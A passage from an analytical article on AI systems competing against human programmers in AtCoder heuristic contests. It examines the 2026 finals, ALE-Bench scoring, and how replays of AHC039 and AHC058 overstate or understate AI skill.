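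| Dębiak a finalist | Yes | No |

### The new format

Entrants again had one task, and AtCoder again decided the final ranking by using new instances to test each entrant's last submission that compiled. If the match began at 9 a.m. on the first day and ended at 7 p.m. on the second, the same clock times as in 2025, entrants could submit for 24 hours in all and make about 288 submissions, more than twice as many as in 2025. By the formula given earlier, the extra submissions would make the overstatement from choosing the best provisional score only about 9 per cent larger.

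AtCoder called the extra prize the Humanity Prevails Award, echoing Dębiak's post from the year before. Only the first-place finalist could win it, and only by beating the AI. Winning both prizes would have earned a finalist 1.6 million yen, more than three times what Dębiak won in 2025. At the award ceremony, the organisers instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division of the finals.

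### Could the AI work overnight?

The overnight rule closes submissions for ten hours but does not mention work on the programs. An AI system could write and test new versions all night without breaking the rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI left its system running, which matters because the break was as long as the entire 2025 match.

Most of the finalists probably spent much of that time asleep. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), nine of the twelve say they usually sleep between six and ten hours. If the organisers allowed it, a finalist could leave a computer searching for better parameter settings while asleep. But it would only tune a scheme the finalist had already programmed, while an AI agent could also try new schemes.

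The break could therefore have helped either side. If OpenAI's system stopped at 22:00, the humans gained a night to think about the task without the AI making progress. If it kept running, it gained up to ten hours while the humans were mostly resting.

The submission records could indicate whether the AI worked overnight. If its first program after 08:00 was much better than its last one before 22:00, it almost certainly did. If the score hardly changed, the AI may have stopped, or it may have worked all night without finding anything useful.

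### Who the AI had to beat

Eleven of the twelve finalists came from Japan and one, nikaj, from Georgia. Their ratings ranged from 2,904 to 3,332, and the lowest was more than 300 points above the 2,592 that Sakana AI had calculated for ALE-Agent. nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as the goal for the final, and yosupo, who had finished second to ALE-Agent in December, told AtCoder that ChatGPT Pro had joined the list of programmers to respect.

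The finalists ranked 2nd to 13th in qualifying, so the top qualifier evidently did not take part and the 13th-ranked contestant took the open spot.

Several finalists had also competed in 2025. terry_u16 had come second to Dębiak in the ordinary standings, which left out the AI, and montplusa had come fifth. nikaj seems to have come third, judging by their answers. OpenAI's 2025 system had finished ahead of all of them, since only Dębiak beat it.

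The AI's rise from second place to first is weaker evidence of progress than it first appears, because the one person who had beaten OpenAI's system did not compete in 2026. A system no better than the old one might have won. The margin of victory is better evidence, as is the AI's success on a task chosen to help humans.

### A task designed to help humans

Understanding AI reports the organisers' aim, which they could have pursued in several ways. One would be to set a task in which the choice of scheme matters much more than tuning, since Iwata thought the scheme had decided the 2025 match. Shun_PI, a finalist in 2026, described the hardest problems as those where a contestant can't even get started without "a genius greedy approach". But ALE-Agent's victory in AHC058 showed that such a task doesn't guarantee a human win.

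The organisers could also make testing slower or less informative. If each instance took a minute instead of two seconds, a 16-core computer would need more than two hours to test a program on 2,000 instances. Noisy scores also slow testing, because entrants need more tests to detect the same improvement. nikaj told AtCoder that low-variance problems are enjoyable because they make testing faster. A slow or noisy task would hinder an agent that improves its program through thousands of trials, but an entrant with 1,000 cores could still run the two-hour test in two minutes.

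A more direct method is to try candidate tasks on current AI models and keep one that they do badly on, much as tomerun did for AHC060. But organisers can only test the models they have, and OpenAI can enter one that it has not yet released. If organisers choose a task in January because the best public model does badly on it, OpenAI may have a new internal model that can handle it by July.

The significance of the AI's large margin depends on which method the organisers used. If the task really depended on finding an unusual scheme, the margin is strong evidence that such systems can do more than refine familiar ones. If the task mainly made testing require more computation, the AI might have won because it had more computing power. The winning program would help to distinguish these cases. A scheme that no finalist had tried would suggest that the AI had a better idea, while a finalist's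 scheme with better parameters and faster code would suggest that it won by tuning.

Understanding AI says that current models find "impressive, elegant solutions" much faster than people do. This fits the first explanation better, but it is a judgement about AI models in general, not about the winning heuristic program.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system on the live stream of the algorithm division. According to The Decoder, he said the model, run by a small software "harness", was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. He was speaking a day after the heuristic match, for which OpenAI probably used much the same system.

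He gave no figure for computing power, and the small harness could still have used a lot of it. A few dozen lines of code can start one copy of a model or 10,000, and can keep them working for two days. Sakana AI reported a cost of about $1,300 for ALE-Agent's win, which took four hours. At that rate, a run of 34 hours, including the night, would cost about $11,000, but OpenAI may have spent much less or many times more.

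Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months earlier. This suggests that the 2026 entrant was much stronger than the o3-like model of July 2025, which was a full year older. But he was comparing the company's systems on a different kind of contest, so his remark doesn't measure progress on heuristic tasks.

OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 is more useful to outsiders than the little the company disclosed in 2025. Anyone with access to that model could build a simple harness, give it the 2026 task and see how close it came to the winning score. If a cheap run came close, the model would account for most of the result. If even expensive runs fell far short, OpenAI's harness or computing power probably mattered, or its internal model was better than the comparison suggests.

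### The scores

The scores The Decoder reports, 8,300 points for OpenAI and 4,300 for the runner-up, tour1st, come from the algorithm division, which OpenAI's system won by solving all five problems. The heuristic finalists did not include tour1st.

An unconfirmed figure of about 50 billion points for the AI in the heuristic match has circulated online. GovTech gives OpenAI's 2025 total as 1.65 trillion, about 33 times as much, but these totals depend heavily on the number of instances, so the difference may not mean that the AI performed worse.

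If AtCoder used the same formula as in 2025, with 50 provisional instances and 2,000 in the system test, the maximum provisional score was 50 billion. If so, and if the figure came from the provisional ranking, the AI had the best answer or one very close to it on almost every instance. That would fit Dębiak's description of the match.

Under the same assumptions, the winning total in the system test could not be 50 billion. At least one entrant earns a billion points on each instance, so the entrants' totals add up to at least two trillion. With twelve humans and the AI, the average is at least about 154 billion, and the winner must have at least the average. Someone may have reported a provisional score as a final one, or AtCoder may have changed the formula or the number of instances.

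Totals from different years would not be comparable even if the tests were the same size, because relative scores depend on the other entrants' answers to that year's task. A weaker program could earn the same percentage as a stronger one if its opponents were also weaker.

Readers would also learn little about the AI's margin from its total without knowing the runner-up's. If the AI had the best answer on every instance, a runner-up with 40 billion of the 50 billion possible points would have had costs roughly 25 per cent higher than the AI's, while one with 49 billion would have had costs only about 2 per cent higher.

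### "At least a few more days"

Dębiak told Understanding AI he guessed humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that the number was hard to predict exactly. If "a few" means three, they would have needed at least five days instead of two.

Improvement in a heuristic contest usually slows down, which makes such estimates uncertain. Suppose lower scores are better, the AI finishes with 300 and the best human with 400. Suppose also that the human's approach has a limit, and that every two days of further work halve the distance to it. The time needed to catch up depends very much on where the limit is:

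| Best score the human's approach can reach | Extra days needed to reach 300 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2 |
| 280 | 5 |
| 295 | 9 |
| 305 | Never |

The limits in the last two rows differ by only about 3 per cent, and nobody knows the exact limit of an approach while still working on it. A new idea could replace the approach at any time. Dębiak was therefore sensible to say "at least", and his estimate is best read as a judgement that the humans were not close. He has long experience of these contests, but he was judging other people's progress on a task he had not faced as a finalist.

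His estimate also gives the humans extra days but keeps the AI's score fixed. In a real five-day contest, the AI could keep improving its score too, so the estimate doesn't imply that humans would have caught up in a longer match.

Understanding AI concludes that 2026 was probably the last time humans had a realistic chance of winning a programming contest against the best AI models. Dębiak's estimate supports this for finals lasting a day or two, since the humans finished far behind despite having extra time and a favourable task. The estimate is weaker support for a contest lasting two weeks.

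### Do longer contests favour humans?

There were good reasons in 2025 to expect a longer final to help the humans. In tests by Imajuku and colleagues, ALE-Agent had done much better on short tasks than on long ones, although it had at most four hours for either. AtCoder had also written in its June 2025 rules on generative AI that automated trial and error was most effective in short contests.

The 2026 result refutes the simplest version of this prediction, that two days would be enough for humans to beat the best AI. It is still consistent with a more cautious version, that extra time helps humans more than it helps AI, even if the AI still wins.

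A rough calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a person can try one scheme every five hours, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being excellent. Suppose an AI can try ten schemes an hour, each with a 2 per cent chance, and both work only while submissions are open:

| Time available | Person finds an excellent scheme | AI finds an excellent scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 per cent | 87 per cent |
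| 24 hours, about five schemes for the person | 67 per cent | 99 per cent |

The extra time improves the person's chances by 31 percentage points and the AI's by only 12, because the AI was already likely to succeed in ten hours, but the AI remains ahead. Working through the night would hardly help the AI in this example.

The opposite can happen if both sides already have a good scheme and spend the second day mainly tuning it. An AI that can write and test hundreds of versions may then gain more from that day than a tired finalist. Which effect is larger depends on how soon each side runs out of useful ideas, which will vary by task.

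We can't separate these effects by comparing the two finals, because the model, the task, the length and the human field all changed. If the longer match and the new task helped the humans, the improvement in OpenAI's system must have outweighed both. But the same result is possible if the extra time helped the AI, or if the task favoured humans less than the organisers intended.

A comparison within the 2026 match would be more informative, because the task, the model and the finalists would be the same in both rankings. AtCoder could take each entrant's last submission from the first ten hours, run it on the system-test instances, and compare the results with the final ones. If the AI's lead over the best human shrank, say from 40 per cent after ten hours to 25 per cent at the end, the extra time helped the humans more than the AI. A growing lead would mean the opposite.

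That test would be slightly biased, because people plan differently when they have two days. A finalist might spend the first day on an ambitious scheme that doesn't work until the second, and so look weaker after ten hours than they would in a ten-hour match. The AI might also spread its work over both days, depending on its instructions.

OpenAI could measure the effect of the better model by running its 2026 system for ten hours on the 2025 robot task. The task, the time and the programs by Dębiak and the other finalists would be the same as in the original match. The main risk is that the newer model may have learned from discussions of the 2025 task in its training data.

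## How much does a rank on one task say about optimisation skill?

The 2025 and 2026 finals had one task each. After winning in 2025, Dębiak said that the AI could have won easily on a different problem. We can't tell from the 2,000 instances in the system test whether he was right, because they all belonged to the same robot task.

### Skill, fit and instance noise

We can split an entrant's result into three parts:

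result = general skill + fit to the task + instance noise

General skill is the average result the entrant would get over all the tasks AtCoder might set. Fit is how far the entrant's program for this task is above or below that average. For example, the entrant may know a method that suits the task or have a good idea that day. Instance noise is luck in which instances the generator produces.

Let τ be the standard deviation of fit from task to task, and σ the standard deviation of a program's result from instance to instance. If an entrant attempts k tasks with n instances each, their average result typically differs from their general skill by

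√((τ² + σ²/n) / k)

Extra instances increase n, which shrinks only the σ² term. The error from fit gets smaller only when there are more tasks.

For illustration, let fit vary by 400 of AtCoder's performance points, and let instance noise be 100 points when a task has 50 instances:

| Design | Instance noise on each task | Typical error as a measure of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 50 instances | 100 points | 412 points |
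| 1 task, 2,000 instances | 16 points | 400 points |
| 1 task, 200,000 instances | 2 points | 400 points |
| 10 tasks, 200 instances each | 50 points | 127 points |
| 40 tasks, 50 instances each | 100 points | 65 points |

The second, fourth and fifth designs all use 2,000 instances. Spreading them over 40 tasks cuts the error from 400 points to 65, while running a hundred times as many instances on a single task barely reduces it.

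We can use the same figures to test Dębiak's remark that the AI would have won easily on some other problem. Suppose his general skill was 200 points higher than the AI's, and fit varies independently for each of them with a standard deviation of 400 points. The difference between their results then has a standard deviation of about 566 points. The AI would finish ahead of him on 36 per cent of tasks, and at least 200 points ahead on 24 per cent. His remark could therefore be right even if he was the better entrant overall.

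His win is also weak evidence about which of them was better. If we had thought before the match that he was equally likely to be 200 points stronger or 200 points weaker, his win alone would raise the chance that he was stronger from 50 to 64 per cent.

We should therefore expect an entrant who ranks high on one task to do well on the next, but to finish closer to the average. If general skill varies by 300 points among entrants, someone who finishes 500 points above average on one task can be expected to finish about 180 above average on the next. If they had averaged 500 points above the field over 40 tasks, we could expect about 480.

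### How ALE-Bench turns 40 tasks into one scale

ALE-Bench, a benchmark that Sakana AI and AtCoder built from past contests, tests AI systems on 40 tasks. Imajuku and colleagues chose them from those AtCoder set between March 2021 and April 2025, taking 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. A ten-task version allows quicker comparisons. An AHC administrator picked its five short and five long tasks to cover a range of subjects, and made it harder than the full set.

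An AI system receives the task statement and can run its programs on public instances, 50 per task in the full version and five in the ten-task version, as well as on instances it generates. When it is ready, or when time runs out, it submits one program, which is tested once on private instances. The full version uses the instances that decided the original contest. To save time, the ten-task version uses only the first tenth of them for long contests.

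The benchmark then converts the private score into a performance value:

1. It adds up the program's scores on the private instances. If the contest used relative scores, it recalculates them for every human entrant with the AI included.
2. It finds the rank that this total would have earned in the original contest.
3. It looks up the performance value that AtCoder gave to the person who finished at that rank.

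A performance value is roughly the rating of a contestant we would expect to finish at that rank against that field, and it usually lies between 0 and 3,500. When a tie among the humans leaves a rank empty, the benchmark interpolates, so if 99th place earned 2,000 points and 102nd earned 1,985, an AI in 100th place would get 1,995.

This puts very different tasks on one scale. We can't compare a total of 550,000 fish in one contest with a total cost of 12 million in another, but we can compare a performance of 1,500 in both. The scale also depends on how close together the human scores were. Near the top of a close contest, a program that is 1 per cent better may gain several places.

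### Average performance and rating

AtCoder also combines a person's performances into an overall rating. *AHC's New Rating System* explains that since 2025 results have counted for less as they age. Each short contest in 2025 had half the weight of a long one, because AtCoder planned twelve short contests and six long ones. The rating favours high results so that people will try risky ideas and enter contests they might do badly in.

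A simplified rating shows what this does to an uneven entrant. Sort the results from best to worst, and give each one half the weight of the one before:

| Entrant | Four results | Average | Simplified rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,600, 1,600, 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Uneven | 2,400, 1,300, 1,000, 900 | 1,400 | 1,820 |

The uneven entrant has the higher rating but did worse on three of the four tasks. AtCoder's actual formula is different, but Imajuku and colleagues warn that it overrates AI systems in the same way, and they recommend using the plain average instead.

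OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,104 on the full 40-task benchmark, in the top 12 per cent of active human contestants. On the ten-task version its rating was 1,386, near the middle. The researchers calculated the lower rating from the model's existing results on those ten tasks. Its average performance fell by much less, from 1,520 to 1,411. A few excellent results can lift a rating, and a system has more chances to produce them on 40 tasks than on ten.

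### The results of June 2025

The first published results are now mainly of historical interest because all the models tested are old. Imajuku and colleagues gave 22 language models a single attempt at each task, with up to four corrections if the program failed. The best model, o3-high, averaged 1,044 points, while human contestants averaged 1,260. No model reached 2,000 on any task when writing in C++, the programming language that produced the best results overall.

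Four models then had up to four hours per task to revise their programs using the public scores. The best, o4-mini-high, averaged 1,520, which would put it in the top 22 per cent of people. It averaged 1,677 on short tasks but only 1,307 on long ones.

Its results on individual tasks ranged from 791 to 2,545, with a standard deviation of about 410 points. Half of them were below 1,400. All six results above 2,000 came from short tasks that suit simulated annealing. The next table compares the model with people who had similar ratings:

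| | o4-mini-high | People rated 2,050 to 2,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1,520 | 1,653 |
| Results of 1,600 or more | 32.5 per cent | 56.2 per cent |
| Results of 2,000 or more | 15.0 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| Results of 2,400 or more | 5.0 per cent | 4.0 per cent |

The model had outstanding results about as often as these people did, but good results much less often. Its best results alone would make it look like a much stronger contestant than it was.

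People's results vary a lot too. The human percentages in the table are about what we would expect if results varied by 440 points from contest to contest, although some of that variation comes from differences between the people in the group and from their improvement over the years. Even contestants rated between 2,500 and 2,600 reached 2,400 in only 27 per cent of their contests. The 400 points used in the earlier calculation is therefore realistic for humans as well as for AI.

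GPT-4.1 mini averaged 303 points less than o4-mini-high, a large difference, but it did better on seven of the 40 tasks and tied on another. If the two had competed on just one of these tasks, chosen at random, the weaker model would have had about a one in six chance of winning.

Some of the variation has little to do with algorithms. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 of the two seconds allowed. Slight changes in speed pushed a few instances over the limit, and the benchmark then scored the whole submission zero. The model's performance on AHC020 was −70, while o4-mini-high got its best result on the same task.

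Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that 40 tasks is few for a benchmark, but argue that results are fairly stable because each contest involves so much trial and error that lucky and unlucky steps even out. That is a reasonable argument about luck within a task, but it doesn't address how well a system's methods suit the task. A system that depends on simulated annealing will not get better at a task that needs something else just by making a hundred attempts. With a spread of 410 points, the typical error is about 65 points for an average over 40 tasks and about 130 for an average over ten.

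Comparisons between two systems can be more precise than this, because some tasks are hard for all current models and that part of the variation cancels out. But each configuration ran only once, so luck affects these figures more than it would have with repeated runs.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The 21 March 2026 version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) replaces the original results with newer ones. In its cheapest setting, a model makes 15 attempts at a task, and Sakana AI keeps the one with the median score on 50 local instances so that the program is typical rather than lucky.

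Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* summarises these data for 102 models with five different amounts of refinement, but it reports only how often a model's final program was accepted as valid, not how well the program optimised. By that measure, o4-mini-high (98 per cent) is ahead of Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 (96 per cent). Nearly every serious entrant in a heuristic contest has a valid program, so this measure hardly separates strong entrants from weak ones.

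*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) compares more recent leaderboard scores for one task, AHC039. With 16 rounds of refinement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 589,508 for about $60, 4 per cent more than the 566,997 scored by the human winner of the live contest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 549,790 for about $48 with the same number of rounds, and 543,052 for less than $2 with one. Using 16 rounds instead of one cost 26 times as much and raised its score by 1.2 per cent.

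On this task, the best model on the leaderboard has beaten the winning human score by a wide margin. How far that holds for the other 39 tasks depends on how much results vary between tasks, which can't be judged from one task.

### Replaying contests that everyone can read about

A model's training data may include published solutions to ALE-Bench's tasks. The benchmark's rules forbid AI systems to visit web pages that mention AtCoder or the task by name, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. Even a model that can't reproduce any code might have learned that simulated annealing works well on a certain task, and choosing the right approach can be a large part of solving it.

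Imajuku and colleagues checked whether the models had benefited from seeing the tasks or their solutions in training. They plotted each model's performance against the contest date and saw no notable drop for tasks newer than the model's training data. An AtCoder organiser who knew the leading human solutions also read the 12 programs that had reached 2,000 points in the four-hour runs, and found none that resembled a human submission closely enough to suggest plagiarism.

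The first test could have missed a moderate effect, such as a 100-point advantage from having read the solutions. If ten of the 40 tasks were newer than a model's training data and its results vary by 410 points, the difference between its averages on old and new tasks has a typical error of 150 points.

The test doesn't work for newer models, because the last task in the benchmark dates from spring 2025. For a model with training data from 2026, there are no newer tasks to compare with the old ones. Its training data may also include AI-written programs, since researchers have published several for AHC039.

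Copying can't easily explain the highest scores. A model that reproduced the winning human program for AHC039 would score about 566,997, and GPT-6 Astra scored considerably higher. But it might have started from a published program and improved it, or from one of the better versions that people often write after a contest.

A replay also removes the deadline and the opponents. The people on the old ranking had four hours and had never seen the task. Researchers replaying it can run a system again if it crashes, try several sets of instructions, and choose which result to publish. ALE-Bench limits this by setting a timer and allowing one private test per session, but a team can still start another session.

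The replay is harder for the AI in one respect. Live contestants can see the provisional ranking, from which they can judge how much better a program could be and sometimes guess how to improve it. ALE-Bench omits the ranking because AtCoder keeps the data confidential.

### From fifth to second on AHC039

Researchers often describe a replay by the rank that the program "would have" earned. The best-known case is AHC039, a four-hour contest from 2024. Given a map of mackerel and sardines, the program draws a closed net around some of them, using only horizontal and vertical lines and a limited total length. The score on each instance is the number of mackerel inside the net minus the number of sardines inside, plus one, with a minimum of zero. The private test has 150 instances.

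ALE-Agent's program for this task, which it wrote after the contest, would have come fifth. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that improved the program enough that it would have come second. ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive of programs, uses several language models to revise or combine them, and rejects revisions that are too similar to existing ones. It started from ALE-Agent's best program for each task in the ten-task version and ran for 50 rounds.

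On AHC039, ShinkaEvolve made two main changes to ALE-Agent's program, which already stored the fish in a tree where each branch covers one region of the map. The first was to record how many fish each branch contained, so the program could count a whole region in one step and had time for more trials. The second was a new simulated annealing move that finds a fish on the wrong side of the net, such as a mackerel outside it, and shifts the nearest edge to put that fish on the right side. A random change to the net would rarely do this.

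These are good ideas, but the improvement was smaller than the change in rank suggests. The score rose by 1.3 per cent, from 550,647 to 558,026, which is less than the average gain of about 2.3 per cent over the ten tasks. This raised the rank by three places because the leading human scores were close together.

Lange and colleagues note that ShinkaEvolve's programs tended to stay close to the ones it started from. The claim is therefore that the system can improve a very good program. That is useful, but a contestant in a live contest has to start without one.

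AHC039 was also an unusually good task for ALE-Agent. Its performance was 2,880 there and averaged 1,768 on the other nine tasks. *KAPSO* (2026), which presents a rival system called Leeroo, points out that ALE-Agent did much worse on similar short contests. Leeroo scored 570 points less than ALE-Agent on AHC039 but 30 points more on average over all ten tasks. Without AHC039, Leeroo's average lead is 97 points. Neither lead is convincing with only ten tasks, but comparing the two systems on AHC039 alone would have made ALE-Agent look far superior.

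ShinkaEvolve's advantage over simpler methods looks similarly dependent on the task. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares it with two simple ways of sampling programs from a language model, allowing each method 50 programs per task. Both simple methods did better than ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. One of them averaged worse than the other, mainly because of a poor result on AHC039 that the researchers suspect is an outlier.

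### First place by 65 fish

Three more results from 2026 would have won the contest. The table shows them with the leading human scores and the earlier AI programs:

| Program for AHC039 | Score | Rank in the original contest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 16 rounds of refinement | 589,508 | Would have been 1st |
| Claude Opus 5, best of ten runs | 574,737 | Would have been 1st |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | Would have been 1st |
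| terry_u16 | 566,997 | 1st |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | Would have been 2nd |
| Second-placed human | 557,212 | 2nd |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | Would have been 5th |
| Claude Opus 5, average of ten runs | 550,220 | Would have been 5th |
| Fifth-placed human | 549,746 | 5th |

TTT-Discover, the system from *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keeps training a language model on the problem it is solving. Like ShinkaEvolve, it started from ALE-Agent's program. It scored 65 points more than the human winner, terry_u16, a lead of less than half a fish per instance.

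TTT-Discover's winning margin is far too small to show which program is better. When Liang and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve's published program again, it scored 561,511 instead of 558,026. These two scores differ by more than 50 times TTT-Discover's winning margin. The programs search until their time runs out, so a slightly faster or slower machine changes their answers.

TTT-Discover reports results for both AtCoder tasks it tried, so it does not hide any failures. But it chose AHC039 because ShinkaEvolve had done well on it, and AHC058 because ALE-Agent had won it live, so AI systems had already succeeded on both tasks. Two wins on tasks chosen this way are weak evidence of how the method would do in other contests.

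The result on AHC058 is the stronger of the two in one respect, because TTT-Discover started without an existing program. It scored 0.09 per cent higher than the best human in the contest. The extra training made a much larger difference on AHC058 than on AHC039. Without it, the best of 25,600 programs drawn from the same language model would have come fourth on AHC039. On AHC058 the best scored about 772 million, well below the setter's plain annealing program, which would have come 46th.

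TTT-Discover also generated 25,600 programs on each task, at a cost of around $500. To do that within a four-hour contest, it would have had to write and test more than 100 programs a minute. Live entrants have to meet the deadline, and a system that "would have placed first" may not be able to.

### The same model in fifth place and first

Liang and colleagues repeated their runs, which most studies of AHC039 have not done. They gave Claude Opus 5 up to 15 half-hour sessions to improve a program, and did this ten times with the same instructions. The average score would have come fifth in the original contest, and the best score would have won it.

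The best run was 4.5 per cent better than the average one, while the human winner was 3.1 per cent ahead of fifth place. A team that runs a system ten times and reports the best result can therefore gain more from luck than the gap between first and fifth. Hidden instances do not correct this, because each program's private score is a roughly accurate measure of how good that program is at the task.

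The study mainly examined the effect of a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. One statement, labelled "openness", told the agent to prefer bold changes to small adjustments. With the same model, it raised the average score on AHC039 from 550,220 to 571,927, equivalent to moving from fifth place to first. Another, labelled "conservation", told the agent to take small, well-tested steps, and the average fell to 511,544.

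These effects also varied by task. A third statement of values was an instruction to write programs that people could follow and to consider everyone the work affects. With it, the agent's average was slightly higher on AHC039 than without any statement, but 38 per cent lower in the number game 2048. A researcher who adjusted the instructions using AHC039 alone might make the system worse at other tasks.

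The runs also lasted up to seven and a half hours, almost twice as long as the contest, so even the average score is not a fair estimate of how the model would have done live.

### What live wins and benchmarks add to each other

A live win avoids most of the weaknesses of a replay. The task is new, the system has to finish on time, and its developers can't pick the best of ten runs afterwards or choose a task they already know suits it. ALE-Agent's live win in AHC058 is therefore better evidence of what an AI system could do in a contest than TTT-Discover's slightly higher score on the same task weeks later.

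Someone who enters many live contests can still highlight the best result. Sakana AI has reported ALE-Agent's lower ranks as well as its win, so readers can judge the win in context. OpenAI entered two systems in the heuristic finals, and each has a live result there on only one task.

A benchmark can show whether a system that won once is good at many kinds of task. Researchers can also use it to repeat runs, compare models on identical tasks, and remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. If OpenAI ran its 2026 system on all 40 tasks, the average would measure its general skill with a typical error of about 65 points, not counting any advantage from having trained on the solutions. After a second live win, the error would still be about 280 points, even if the system had not changed between the two wins.

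The best evidence would come from entering the same system in every open contest for a year and publishing all its ranks. With 10 to 18 contests a year and a spread of 400 points, the average would typically be off by about 95 to 125 points. This would be less precise than ALE-Bench, but every task would be new. The developers would have to leave the system unchanged for the whole year, even though they would probably have a much better model by the end.
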